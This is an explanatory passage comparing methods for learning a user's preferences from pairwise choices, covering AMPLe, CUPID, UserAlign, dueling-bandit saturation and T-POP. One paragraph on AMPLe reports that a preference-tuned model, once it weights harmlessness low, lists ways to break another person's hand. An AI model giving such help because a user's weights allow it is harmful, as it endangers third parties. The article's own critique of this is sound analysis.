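H is the uncertainty about the pick, measured in bits. It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 when the pick is certain. The first term measures how hard the pick is for the system to predict, and the second measures how unsure users themselves would be.

Suppose a chatbot's user is equally likely to be someone who wants accuracy or someone who wants brevity:

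| Pair of answers | Accuracy lover picks the first | Brevity lover picks the first | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and short, or wrong and long | 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 0 bits |
| Two nearly identical answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Accurate and long, or rough and short | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.71 bits |

A choice between accuracy and brevity is informative because the two kinds of user would choose differently and each would be fairly sure. One pick changes the odds between them from 1:1 to 19:1. A choice between an accurate, short answer and a wrong, long one doesn't tell them apart, because both would pick the first. Neither does a choice between nearly identical answers, because either user could pick either one.

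The researchers tested both rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. However, the participants had first ranked the features by importance, to encourage them to choose consistently. Users who haven't thought about their priorities may find the same questions harder.

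Bıyık and colleagues also proved when the robot should stop asking questions. If each question burdens the user, for example by taking time, the robot should stop once no question is expected to give enough information to justify its burden. It shouldn't keep asking in the hope of a better question later, because on average each reply makes the remaining questions less informative.

### AMPLe: halving the possible weights

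*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) applied this approach to language models with a method called AMPLe. Existing software scores each answer on every quality. In one test, the qualities were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. A user's profile, w, is a set of weights that add up to 1, and the utility of an answer is the weighted sum of its scores. A language model trained to follow such profiles can write for any user whose weights are known. Weights can't be negative, so the lowest possible weight on humour for a user who dislikes it is zero.

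AMPLe starts with every profile equally likely. After each pick, it multiplies the probability of each profile by

L(w) = (1 − 2γ) × σ(β × d(w)) + γ

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here d(w) is the utility of the picked answer minus the utility of the rejected one, according to profile w. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and γ is a number from 0 up to ½.

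With γ = 0, this is the ordinary Bayesian update. AMPLe uses a positive γ and sets β to infinity, which turns the smooth logistic curve into a step. L is then 1 − γ for every profile that predicts the user's choice and γ for every profile that predicts the opposite.

The step removes a bias that can arise when β doesn't match the user's real consistency. In the paper's example, a perfectly consistent user gives one quality a weight of 0.1 and another a weight of 0.9. Most pairs are easy, because one answer is better on the minor quality and equal on the major one. Everyone would pick the better answer, so these picks should provide no information about the weights. But with β = 1, the ordinary update favours profiles with a high weight on the minor quality, because they assign the easy pick a higher probability.

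If there are 19 easy pairs for every informative one, the estimate puts all the weight on the quality that hardly matters to this user, and more comparisons in the same proportions don't help. The weights must add up to 1, so they can't grow to make up for a β that is too small. A correct β would normally prevent the bias, but nobody knows a new user's consistency in advance.

The other change, a positive γ, limits the effect of mistaken picks. With a step and γ = 0, one mistaken pick would rule out the true profile for good. With γ = 0.2, it makes the true profile only four times less likely relative to the profiles that predicted the pick, and one correct pick that separates the same profiles reverses this.

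AMPLe chooses pairs using a rule from generalized binary search, in which each question tries to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, found conditions under which the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities, even if some replies are wrong. The version that tolerates errors lowers the probability of any possibility that disagrees with a reply, but doesn't delete it. AMPLe does the same with profiles. For every available pair, it adds up the probabilities of the profiles that predict each pick, and it shows the pair with the most even split.

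This brings back part of the problem with volume removal. AMPLe leaves out pairs with identical scores, but its update treats every other pair as equally easy for the user. Under that assumption, the most even split is also the most informative, so a pair like 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second looks like an excellent question. γ makes a wrong reply less harmful, but it doesn't stop AMPLe from asking questions the user can't decide.

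The guarantee comes from a theorem in Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*. As comparisons accumulate, the chance that the estimated profile is further than a distance ε from the true one falls towards zero. The available pairs determine ε, because two profiles can be told apart only if they disagree about at least one pair. The guarantee also requires γ to be larger than the user's error rate on the hardest pair. With a noisy user and 1,000 pairs, that rate is probably close to 50%, but the experiments on different values of γ covered only 0.1 to 0.3. Oh and colleagues also didn't establish how fast the error falls, so a designer can't use the guarantee to work out how many comparisons to ask for.

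The only evidence for this comes from simulated users. The table shows how often the profile estimated after 20 comparisons ranked a pair of answers differently from the true profile. The noisy users picked the worse answer in about 10% of the assistant pairs and 20% of the summary pairs.

| Method | Assistant, consistent user | Assistant, noisy user | Summaries, consistent user | Summaries, noisy user |
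|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLe | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| Random pairs, AMPLe's update | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| Chosen pairs, ordinary update | 4.8% | 5.3% | 25.6% | 25.7% |
| Random pairs, ordinary update | 6.1% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 13.2% |

AMPLe did best in every case, but its two parts, active pair selection and its own update rule, don't always help separately. On summaries, choosing pairs actively with the ordinary update was worse than choosing them at random. AMPLe's update can also increase error when there are few picks. After 10 comparisons with a noisy assistant user, random pairs gave an error of 11.0% with AMPLe's update and 5.5% with the ordinary one. After 20 comparisons, even the least accurate method was wrong about only 6% of the assistant pairs, so the exact weights don't affect most of those choices.

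The differences were larger in the answers the model then wrote. After 10 comparisons, simulated users preferred answers based on AMPLe's estimate to those based on the other three methods' estimates 76% to 84% of the time. With four qualities, AMPLe needed about 20 comparisons for a consistent user and 40 for one who made errors in about 10% of pairs. It was less accurate when every comparison used a different question, as is usual in a chat.

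All these simulated users had fixed weights on exactly the qualities that AMPLe scores. The experiments therefore show how quickly AMPLe finds such weights, but they can't show whether real people choose this way.

The list of qualities also determines what a user can trade away. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for the best way to break another person's hand. After five comparisons, the model declines and suggests seeking help. After ten, the estimate is much closer to the simulated user's true profile, and the model lists several ways to do it. By the paper's measure this is an improvement, because harmlessness is one of the qualities a user can weight more or less heavily. A designer who wants a firm limit would have to enforce it outside the weighted sum.

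### CUPID: finding a language model that suits the user

CUPID is for someone who has to choose one language model for a job, such as helping to run a small medical practice. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) treats each model as an arm. In every round, the user writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and picks the better one. The same models come back in later rounds, so what CUPID learns about them applies to new prompts.

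CUPID represents the models' utilities with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Any set of utilities follows a joint bell curve, and a function called the kernel determines how strongly the utilities of similar models are correlated. If two models' utilities have a correlation of 0.8, evidence that raises the estimate for one by 1 point raises the estimate for the other by 0.8. A few duels can therefore provide information about models the user hasn't tried.

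A Gaussian process can describe a user who likes medium-length answers best, or who values detail only up to a point, because it doesn't require utility to be a weighted sum. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues used one in robotics for this reason in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*.

For the picks, CUPID uses a probit model:

P(user picks A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

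Here f is utility, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ now measures noise. The user perceives each answer's utility with a random error of standard deviation σ and picks the answer that seems better. With σ = 1 and a utility gap of 1, A wins 76% of the time, close to the 73% under the Bradley–Terry model.

The probit model is easier to combine with a Gaussian process. CUPID approximates the posterior with a bell curve centred on the posterior's peak (a Laplace approximation), which gives a simple formula for the chance of each pick. Uncertainty about the utilities moves the prediction towards 50%. If the two utilities in the example were uncertain and independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted chance would fall from 76% to 69%.

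Each model's utility also depends on a hidden objective, z. A small model may have a high utility for someone who wants low costs and a low utility for someone who wants thorough answers. CUPID's belief, b(z), gives each objective a share, and Bayes' rule updates it after every pick:

new b(z) ∝ old b(z) × P(pick, given z)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user cares about low cost and a 50% chance that they care about thoroughness. They pick the small model, which had an 80% chance of winning if they cared about low cost and a 30% chance if they cared about thoroughness. The probability that they care about low cost rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 73%.

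The paper also describes these shares as the relative weights of the objectives, but Bayes' rule treats the objectives as competing explanations of the user's picks. If a user cares equally about cost and thoroughness, the belief can settle on whichever explains the picks slightly better. To avoid this, CUPID would need an objective that combines the two. AMPLe doesn't have this problem, because each of its profiles is already a mixture.

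To choose the next duel, CUPID calculates an upper confidence bound for each model and averages it over the belief:

score = Σ b(z) × (estimated utility under z + 1.5 × its standard deviation)

It then adjusts the scores for comments, cost and recent use, and shows the two models with the highest totals.

Users can add a written comment after each round, such as "I need a cheap model". A separate language model compares the comment with a table of facts about all the models and marks which models match. In the next round, the matching models get a bonus of 1.3 times the standard deviation of the current scores. In the paper's illustration, the bonus lifts o4-mini above GPT-5, but GPT-5 nano stays below it because of weak results in earlier rounds.

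Comments matter most at the start, when every model has the same estimated utility, so CUPID asks the user for an initial direction. In robotics, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) similarly proved in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a robot learns most if it collects demonstrations, which give richer information, before it asks for comparisons.

The user also sets a spending limit and a number of rounds. With $0.05 for 10 rounds, the target is half a cent per round. CUPID increases a penalty on expensive models whenever a round costs more than the target and reduces it whenever a round costs less.

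### What CUPID's tests found

The main simulations used 25 OpenAI models and four types of user, with five runs for each type. CUPID found a suitable model in all 20 runs, after an average of 1 to 2.4 rounds, depending on the type of user. Without comments, it also succeeded every time, in 1.6 to 4.2 rounds. A method modelled on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, succeeded in 20% to 100% of runs. RUCB never did better than 33%, which isn't surprising, since it treats each of the 300 possible pairs of models separately and had only 10 rounds.

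A language model played each user by reading two models' specifications, not their answers, and checking them against a list of requirements, such as a maximum price or support for images. Anyone who could state these requirements could find the right models by filtering a spreadsheet. For one type of user, 10 of the 25 models were suitable. The test of success also differed between methods. RUCB had to favour a suitable model for five rounds in a row, while the Arena method had to do so in only two consecutive rankings. The $0.05 budget was not a strict limit, and CUPID's average spending was between $0.056 and $0.070 for three of the four types of user.

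Another experiment gave CUPID unhelpful comments while it searched for the best of 37 models at competition mathematics. The comments were gibberish, irrelevant or the opposite of what the user wanted. The models CUPID chose scored about 79 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 for the Arena method. With a sensible comment, CUPID found the best model, which scored 100. Bad comments therefore did some harm, but the user's picks partly made up for it.

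The studies with people are better evidence about taste. Each of 51 participants used CUPID and the Arena method side by side without knowing which was which. In each round, they wrote one prompt and picked the better of two answers from each system. At the end, each system selected a model, and the participants tried both models on new prompts and rated them from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of participants who rated CUPID's choice higher than, equal to or lower than the Arena method's.

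| What participants looked for | People | Quality: better / equal / worse | Budget: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with 2–4 given requirements | 14 | 36 / 7 / 57% | 50 / 43 / 7% |
| Text, in a field they chose | 12 | 17 / 33 / 50% | 58 / 25 / 17% |
| Text, whatever they liked | 15 | 67 / 20 / 13% | 60 / 27 / 13% |
| Images, whatever they liked | 10 | 50 / 40 / 10% | 70 / 20 / 10% |
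| All | 51 | 43 / 24 / 33% | 59 / 29 / 12% |

The overall difference in quality could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). CUPID did better when participants followed their own taste, where hidden preferences should matter most. But even the result for free choice of text is uncertain (p = 0.058), and each group had only 10 to 15 people. CUPID's advantage on budget is clear, although the Arena method made no attempt to save money and participants saw what each system had spent before they rated it.

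The participants were mostly students or recent graduates, with an average age of 22. The paper doesn't report how many comparisons each person made, so it doesn't show how much effort a good match takes. No group used CUPID without comments, so the studies don't show how much of its performance came from the picks.

### Why the two methods show different pairs

AMPLe asks in order to learn the weights, while CUPID favours models that already look good. Suppose there are four models, and the user's weight on accuracy is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, with the rest on brevity:

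| Model | Accuracy | Brevity | Utility if 0.1 | Utility if 0.4 | Utility if 0.6 | Utility if 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

AMPLe's rule selects C and D, the only pair that splits the four possible weights evenly. If a consistent user picks C, the weight on accuracy must be 0.6 or 0.9, and a second comparison between A and C determines which. However, a user with a weight of 0.6 has to read answers worth 6 and 4 in the first round, when A would have been worth 8.

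If all four models have the same cost and the same bonus for uncertainty, CUPID's rule shows A and B, which have the highest averages. Every user would pick A, so CUPID learns nothing about the weights from the choice. A user with a weight of 0.9 would be better off with C but won't see it until the bonus for uncertainty, the penalty for recent use or a comment brings it into a duel.

CUPID's choice is reasonable for someone who only needs one of these four models, because A is never more than one point below the best. AMPLe's choice is better if the weights will also guide future answers. Once AMPLe has learned that the weight is 0.9, it can predict what this user will think of a model that isn't yet in the table.

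### When the list leaves out what the user cares about

Suppose a user cares about warmth, but AMPLe scores only accuracy and brevity. It has narrowed the weight on accuracy to between 0.45 and 0.55, so it looks for pairs where weights in that range disagree about which answer is better. One answer might be a point more accurate and the other a point briefer. Under any weight in the range, their utilities then differ by at most 0.1 points. If the warmer answer gains 0.5 points for its warmth, the user will usually pick it, whether it is the more accurate one or the briefer one. As AMPLe gets better at finding evenly balanced pairs, warmth decides more of the user's choices.

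AMPLe still counts each pick as evidence about accuracy and brevity. If warmth is unrelated to both, the picks will look like noise. If the warm answers also tend to be long, AMPLe will infer that this user doesn't care about brevity, and more comparisons will strengthen that inference. The user will then get long answers, whether or not they are warm. Nowak proposed a version of generalized binary search for cases where the truth isn't among the possibilities, but even the best mixture of accuracy and brevity doesn't measure warmth.

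CUPID depends less on the list because it estimates each model's utility directly. A consistently warm model can win its duels without any measure of warmth. But CUPID doesn't analyse the text of the answers, so it can't use those wins to find other warm models unless the kernel already treats them as similar.

When a user leaves a comment such as "I'd like a warmer tone", the separate language model has to match it against the table of facts. In the main simulations, that table covered prices, speed, rate limits and technical features, none of which indicates warmth. A related measure can be enough. In the mathematics experiment, CUPID still found the best model when the table contained only scores from a general knowledge test, which tend to be higher for models that are good at mathematics. A comment affects only the choice of the next pair. It doesn't add a quality to the list or change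 how CUPID interprets earlier picks.

A more complete fix would add a new quality based on the comment. In one of AMPLe's experiments, GPT-4 scored summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and a language model could score warmth in the same way. The system could then score the earlier pairs for warmth and recalculate the weights from the user's existing choices. Neither paper tests this, and it works only if the user can name the missing quality.

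Other methods, described in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), learn a small set of basic reward models from data instead of starting with a written list. They then use comparisons to estimate how each user combines these models. Such a method could discover warmth without anyone naming it, if enough people in the data had chosen answers for their warmth.

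## UserAlign: choosing one of twenty answers in ten comparisons

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method for users who may only want one good answer, such as someone asking what to cook tonight. A model writes a fixed pool of answers to the question, usually 20, and UserAlign looks for the one this user would like best, in as few comparisons as possible. It starts from scratch with the next question, whereas AMPLe and CUPID learn priorities that remain useful after the comparisons end.

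The pool has to contain some variety. Half of the answers come from asking the model the same question repeatedly. For the other half, the model lists different interests that a person asking this question might have, then writes one answer for each. A pool of 20 short texts costs about a cent, and a pool of 40 images costs $1.71.

The researchers measure success by the win rate, which is how often the user prefers the selected answer to a default answer the model generated with randomness turned off. The answer with the highest utility also has the highest win rate, so the task is a form of best-arm identification.

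### The favourite and its strongest challenger

UserAlign is based on the theory of logistic bandits, where each try returns a yes or a no, and the chance of a yes is a logistic function of a weighted sum of features. A comparison under the Bradley–Terry model has the same form. The features come from an embedding, which turns a text into a list of 64 numbers (512 for an image) so that similar texts get similar numbers.

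Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the weights to the picks so far by maximum likelihood. The weight vector can't be longer than a limit S, which is 3 in the experiments. Without a limit, a perfectly consistent user would push the estimate towards infinity.
2. Build a confidence set, which contains every weight vector within the limit that explains the picks almost as well as the fitted one.
3. Find the favourite, which is the best answer under the fitted weights. Then find the challenger, which is the answer that could beat the favourite by the most under any weights in the confidence set.
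4. If that possible gain is no more than a threshold ε, stop and serve the favourite. Otherwise, show the user both answers and record the pick.

Pădurean and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this procedure serves an answer whose utility is within ε of the best in the pool. This holds because the confidence set very probably contains the true weights, so the best answer's true lead over the favourite can't be larger than the largest lead the set allows, which is at most ε when the procedure stops.

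They also proved a limit on the number of comparisons. Apart from a constant and a logarithm, it is

S² × κ × K² × (d + ln(1/δ)) / max(ε, Δ)²

where K is the number of answers, d is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest difference in utility between two answers in the pool. κ is 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the most one-sided comparison. It is 4 if every comparison is a coin toss and 22 if the largest utility gap is 3. With 20 answers, 64 features, a largest gap of 3, ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 21 million comparisons. This is a worst case, but it says nothing useful about a session of ten.

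The confidence set also shrinks very slowly. Its formula lets a weight vector's log-likelihood fall short of the best fit by

β = 10d × ln(St/4d + e) + 2(e − 2 + S) × ln(1/δ)

after t comparisons. With 64 features and 199 comparisons, β is about 1,059. But under the paper's assumptions one pick can add at most 3 to the shortfall, so 199 picks can add at most 597. The set therefore still contains every weight vector it started with. The challenger is then always the answer whose features are furthest from the favourite's, whatever the user has picked.

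That probably explains why this version did so badly in simulations. In all four tests with embeddings, it had a lower win rate after 199 comparisons than a much simpler method had after 10. The simpler method shows random pairs, fits the weights in the same way and picks the best answer under those weights.

### Discarding everything a choice contradicts

The version the researchers recommend adds one rule, which treats every pick as error-free and discards all weights under which the user would have preferred the other answer. In the tests with embeddings, the original confidence set excluded no weights, so only this rule narrowed them down.

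The paper's simplest test has only two features, spiciness and how plant-based a dish is. The possible weights then form a disc with a radius of 3. The weight on spice runs from left to right and the weight on plants from bottom to top, so someone who avoids both heat and meat is at the upper left. Suppose this user's weights are (−2.1, 2.1) and the pool has three dishes:

| Dish | Spiciness | Plant-based | Utility for this user |
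|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable curry | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.42 |
| Steak | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Vegetable risotto | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.26 |

With no picks yet, any dish can be the favourite, so suppose it is the curry. The steak is the challenger because its features are furthest from the curry's. The user picks the steak, so UserAlign draws a straight line through the centre of the disc and discards the upper-right half, where the curry would have won.

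The steak is now the favourite, and the risotto could beat it by up to 1.44. The user picks the risotto, which rules out all weight vectors below the horizontal line through the centre. A slice of 53 degrees remains, and the risotto scores highest under every weight vector in it. The possible gain is therefore zero, and UserAlign serves the risotto without comparing it with the curry.

With three features, each pick divides a ball with a plane instead of dividing a disc with a line. In any number of dimensions, each side of such a boundary is called a half-space. Jamieson and Nowak had used half-spaces the same way for ranking, and compared the search to how a doctor finds the right prescription by asking a patient either-or questions.

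### What one mistaken choice does

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user sometimes picks the worse answer, and one such pick removes the true weights for good. Suppose the true weights are (3, 0) and the answers are at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their utilities are 1.5 and 0, so the user picks the worse one 18.2% of the time. Over ten comparisons with the same gap, the chance of at least one mistake is

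1 − 0.818¹⁰ ≈ 87%

Unlike AMPLe, UserAlign has no way to restore weights that a mistaken pick has contradicted.

UserAlign can still serve the right answer after removing the user's true weights, because many different weights have the same best answer. In the example with three dishes, the choice between curry and steak is close, and the user picks the curry 40% of the time. That pick removes the true weights. UserAlign then compares the curry with the risotto, and the user picks the risotto 84% of the time. All the remaining weights rank the risotto first, so UserAlign serves the right dish. Over all possible sequences of picks, the true weights remain in 47% of sessions, but the user gets the risotto in 80%.

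Mistakes are also most common when two answers have similar utility, which is when they matter least. If the answers differ by 0.1, the user picks the worse one 48% of the time, but losing the better one lowers utility by only 0.1.

A user's picks can also contradict each other. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no weights can give the chosen answer the higher utility every time, and only weights that give all three answers the same utility can stay in the set. If contradictory picks leave the set empty, UserAlign replaces it with the fitted weights from step 1. The favourite is by definition the best answer under those weights, so the possible gain is zero and the session ends, even though a contradiction is a sign that the user is unsure and would be a good reason to ask more questions. When UserAlign has to use a fixed number of comparisons, it instead continues with random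 challengers.

Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that users typically have clear and stable preferences in short, single-task sessions like theirs. That may well be true for some tasks, such as choosing dinner, but even a user with stable preferences can make mistakes when two answers are close. UserAlign also avoids showing the same pair twice, so its sessions provide no data on how often people would reverse a choice.

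The researchers checked the assumption in the two-feature food test, using simulated users whose errors followed the Bradley–Terry model. UserAlign still reached high win rates with fewer comparisons than the slower version or random pairs.

### What the features save

In the larger simulations, GPT-4o-mini played users based on short written descriptions, such as a 36-year-old who grew up with classic platform games. It ran at temperature zero, which makes its choices almost repeatable, so these users fit the assumption that people pick without error. The table compares UserAlign at ε = 0.5 with random pairs.

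| Test | UserAlign: average comparisons | UserAlign: win rate | Random pairs: comparisons | Random pairs: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 11.4 | 100% | 10 | 89% |
| Travel | 11.6 | 95% | 10 | 87% |
| General questions | 5.0 | 85% | 5 | 75% |
| Images | 34.1 | 86% | 50 | 84% |

With ε set to zero, UserAlign stopped only when no other answer could be better, and it took an average of 19 to 21 comparisons in the three text tests. This is no saving over a simple knockout, in which the winner of each comparison is compared with the next untried answer. A knockout finds a consistent user's favourite among 20 answers in exactly 19 comparisons and needs no features.

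The reason is that 64 features are too many for 20 answers. Whatever order the 20 are put in, some set of weights will almost always produce it, so an answer can be ruled out only after it has lost at least once. With two features, a weighted sum can produce at most 380 orders, so most comparisons are unnecessary. In the tests with embeddings, the features help by presenting promising answers early, so the user can stop before every answer has been compared.

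The paper doesn't compare UserAlign with a knockout, so it is hard to say how much the early stopping helps. A test with 1,000 food answers comes closest to doing so, because a knockout would reach only 11 of them in ten comparisons. After ten comparisons, UserAlign had a win rate of 91%, against 76% for random pairs and 52% for a random answer.

### The study with 960 people

Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned 120 to each of eight groups. The groups differed in what people judged (food suggestions or images for prompts such as concept art for a game hero), in the method (UserAlign or random pairs) and in whose preferences they followed. Half the participants read a short persona and chose on that character's behalf, while the rest chose for themselves.

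Each participant made 10 comparisons from a pool of 20 answers for the food task, or 20 comparisons from a pool of 40 for the image task. They then compared the default with three candidates: the method's final selection, its selection halfway through, and a random item from the pool. They didn't know which method they were using. Each participant earned $1.80 for a session of about seven and a half minutes.

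The table shows how often the final selection beat the default, with standard errors in brackets. The last column divides UserAlign's lead over random pairs by its lead over a random answer, which gives the share of the gain that comes from how UserAlign chooses pairs.

| Task | Random answer | Random pairs | UserAlign | Share from choosing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, persona | 44.2% (3.2) | 78.3% (3.8) | 89.2% (2.8) | 24% |
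| Food, own taste | 43.8% (3.2) | 76.7% (3.9) | 85.8% (3.2) | 22% |
| Images, persona | 46.9% (3.2) | 81.5% (3.6) | 90.0% (2.7) | 20% |
| Images, own taste | 42.3% (3.2) | 79.2% (3.7) | 82.4% (3.5) | 8% |

Most of the gain comes from asking the user to compare answers, even when the pairs are random. For people following their own taste in food, ten random comparisons raised the win rate by 33 points, and choosing the pairs well added another 9. For images, choosing the pairs well added only 3 points.

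Most of these differences are uncertain on their own. The 9 points for food have a standard error of about 5, and the 3 points for images could easily be due to chance. Only the difference for the food group with personas exceeds two standard errors. But UserAlign was ahead in all four cases, and its average lead of 7.9 points has a standard error of 2.4, so the advantage is very probably real.

Most of UserAlign's improvement came from the first few comparisons. For people following their own taste in food, it reached 79.2% after five comparisons, and five more added less than 7 percentage points, so a designer might reasonably stop at five.

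UserAlign scored higher when participants chose according to a persona than when they followed their own tastes, particularly for images. A persona gives every participant a written standard to check the options against, which probably makes their choices more consistent, so the groups without personas are better evidence about hidden preferences.

The win rate is also a fairly easy test. A random food answer beat the default about 44% of the time, so on average about nine of the 20 answers in the pool were better than the default. UserAlign can get a high win rate by usually finding one of these, even if it doesn't find the best.

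Each win rate is based on one choice per participant, made in the same session as the comparisons. UserAlign keeps showing the current leading answer alongside new ones, so a participant may have picked the same answer several times just minutes earlier. With ten random pairs from a pool of 20, each answer appears only once on average. Some participants may therefore have chosen UserAlign's selection again because they recognised it. The researchers didn't ask participants to choose again the next day or to say whether the suggested dinner was good.

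### Borrowing evidence from similar pairs

UserAlign learns more from each pick by assuming that a weighted sum of features explains all of a user's choices. *Preference Is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) avoids that assumption. Its method keeps a table of win rates for every pair, as RUCB does, and treats each pick as partial evidence about similar pairs.

Suppose a user prefers a manual SUV to an automatic saloon. The method looks for other pairs of similar cars and asks a language model how far this choice applies to them. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 gave a score of 0.75 to a pair made up of another manual SUV and another automatic saloon. The user's original choice then counts as 0.75 of a comparison between the cars in that second pair.

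Borrowed evidence can make an estimate worse as well as better. If a pair already has n direct comparisons, the width of its confidence interval changes by a factor of

√(n(n + 1)) / (n + w)

when the method adds one borrowed pick with weight w. With four direct comparisons and a weight of 1, the interval shrinks by 11%, just as it would after another direct comparison. With a weight of 0 it grows by 12%. The break-even weight is 0.47, so weakly related picks are better left out.

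The saving can be large when the links between pairs are strong. If 100 options form ten groups of ten, the main factor in the bound on regret falls from 100² to 10². But the bound is then divided by the smallest weight in use, so a single weak link can cancel much of the benefit.

The method replaces an assumption about utilities with one about the weights. A borrowed win counts as one full win but only w of a comparison, so the estimate is right only if the chance of a borrowed win is w times the chance of a direct one. Suppose the user would pick the first option 60% of the time in both pairs, and the language model gives a weight of 0.75. Borrowed picks alone would then produce an estimate of 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. Direct comparisons gradually correct this, but a user who makes only ten comparisons won't supply many.

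Wang and colleagues tested the method on five prompts with 20 AI answers each. It had lower regret than RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling, the two methods it builds on. But they simulated the user by scoring the answers with software called a reward model and turning the scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The test therefore left out users whose preferences don't fit a single score per answer, who should benefit most from a method that doesn't assume such scores.

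On a data set of sushi rankings from 5,000 customers, methods that assume a weighted sum of features did worse than methods that use no features. This is a reason for caution about UserAlign, though the sushi test combined everyone's rankings and ran for 2,000 rounds. Even the same paper's test of sparse feedback, on an artificial optimisation problem, ran for 200 rounds, while UserAlign's participants made only 10 comparisons for food.

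### Why near-certain choices say little

A pick shows which answer the user prefers but may reveal very little about how strongly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this problem, which they call saturation, in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so when one answer is much better than the other, the user nearly always picks it, and making it even better hardly changes how often they do.

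The number of comparisons needed to estimate a utility gap with a standard error of 1 is roughly 1 divided by the slope of the curve:

| True utility gap | Chance of picking the better answer | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 405 |

The last column shows κ, which also appears in the limit on UserAlign's comparisons. κ grows exponentially with the gap, and earlier guarantees for dueling bandits often multiplied the whole regret by a power of κ.

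Zhang and colleagues choose pairs in almost the same way as UserAlign, comparing the current favourite with an optimistically chosen challenger. But they score each challenger by its estimated utility plus twice the amount by which it could outperform its estimate against the favourite, which favours challengers that already look good. When both answers are close to the best, they are also close to each other, and the user's choice falls on the steep part of the curve.

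They proved that the exponential factor then appears only in a term that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, and not in the main part of the regret, which grows with the square root of that number. With 64 features and utility gaps of up to 3, the logarithmic term is already in the millions, so this guarantee too is informative only for very long runs.

If only the final recommendation counts, the most informative answers to show may be poor ones. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic bandits that try one option at a time. An option that nearly always succeeds lies on the flat part of the logistic curve, so a worse option on the steep part can reveal more about the weights. In the paper's experiments, trying such worse options could make the best one much easier to identify. A system that has to give good answers while it learns can't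 use poor ones as freely.

Saturation harms UserAlign's choice of an answer less than its decision about when to stop. Doubling all the weights leaves the answers in the same order, so UserAlign can find the best one without knowing how strong the preference is. Near-certain picks are also the least likely to be mistakes, so the half-spaces they produce are the most reliable.

The stopping rule, however, depends on the size of the possible gain in utility. If the user never contradicts a simple preference, the picks set no upper limit on the length of the weight vector, so the only limit is the designer's choice of 3. With a limit of 6 and the same half-spaces, every possible gain would double. An ε of 0.5 would then require as much certainty as 0.25 did before, and the same user would have to answer more questions.

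## T-POP: steering a model's text while the user's taste is being learned

UserAlign can only serve an answer that is already in its pool. If all 20 answers are too long for a user, ten comparisons will only find the least bad one. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the user's picks to change what the model writes next. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small neural network that learns the user's taste and influences every word of the following answers.

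### Adding a reward to each token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. T-POP adds a second number:

score(v) = π(v | y) + ω × r(y + v)

In this formula, y is the text so far, v is a candidate for the next token, and π(v | y) is the probability the language model gives v. The reward, r(y + v), is the small network's estimate of how well the text with v added would suit this user. The weight ω sets how much the reward counts. T-POP adds the token with the highest score to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

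Suppose the text so far is "Standard deviation measures", and the user likes short answers. The model gives "how" a probability of 0.5, and the network gives it a reward of 0.1 because it starts a long clause. The word "spread" has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.6. With ω = 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so T-POP writes "spread", but with ω = 0.1 it would write "how".

The scoring method comes from *ARGS* (2024), which used a reward model of human preferences to guide the text. T-POP's reward starts with no information about the user and changes as the user makes choices. A large reward weight ω is risky because the model's probabilities, which help keep the prose good, can't exceed 1, so the reward can outweigh them. In T-POP's tests, results were best at ω = 1 and worse at 2 and 5. To limit this risk further, T-POP considers only the model's 40 most probable next tokens for each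 of the two texts it is writing.

T-POP has to read these probabilities and override the model's choice, which is impossible with a model available only through a chat window. ID-TAP, a later method by some of the same researchers, avoids this problem. It chooses among 400 written descriptions of how the model should behave and puts the chosen one in the prompt (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Exploration and Persona*). This works with any model, but the method must again choose from a fixed pool, this time of instructions.

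### One round

Each round goes as follows:

1. The user asks a question, and T-POP starts two answers.
2. It writes the first answer greedily, always adding the token with the highest score under the current reward.
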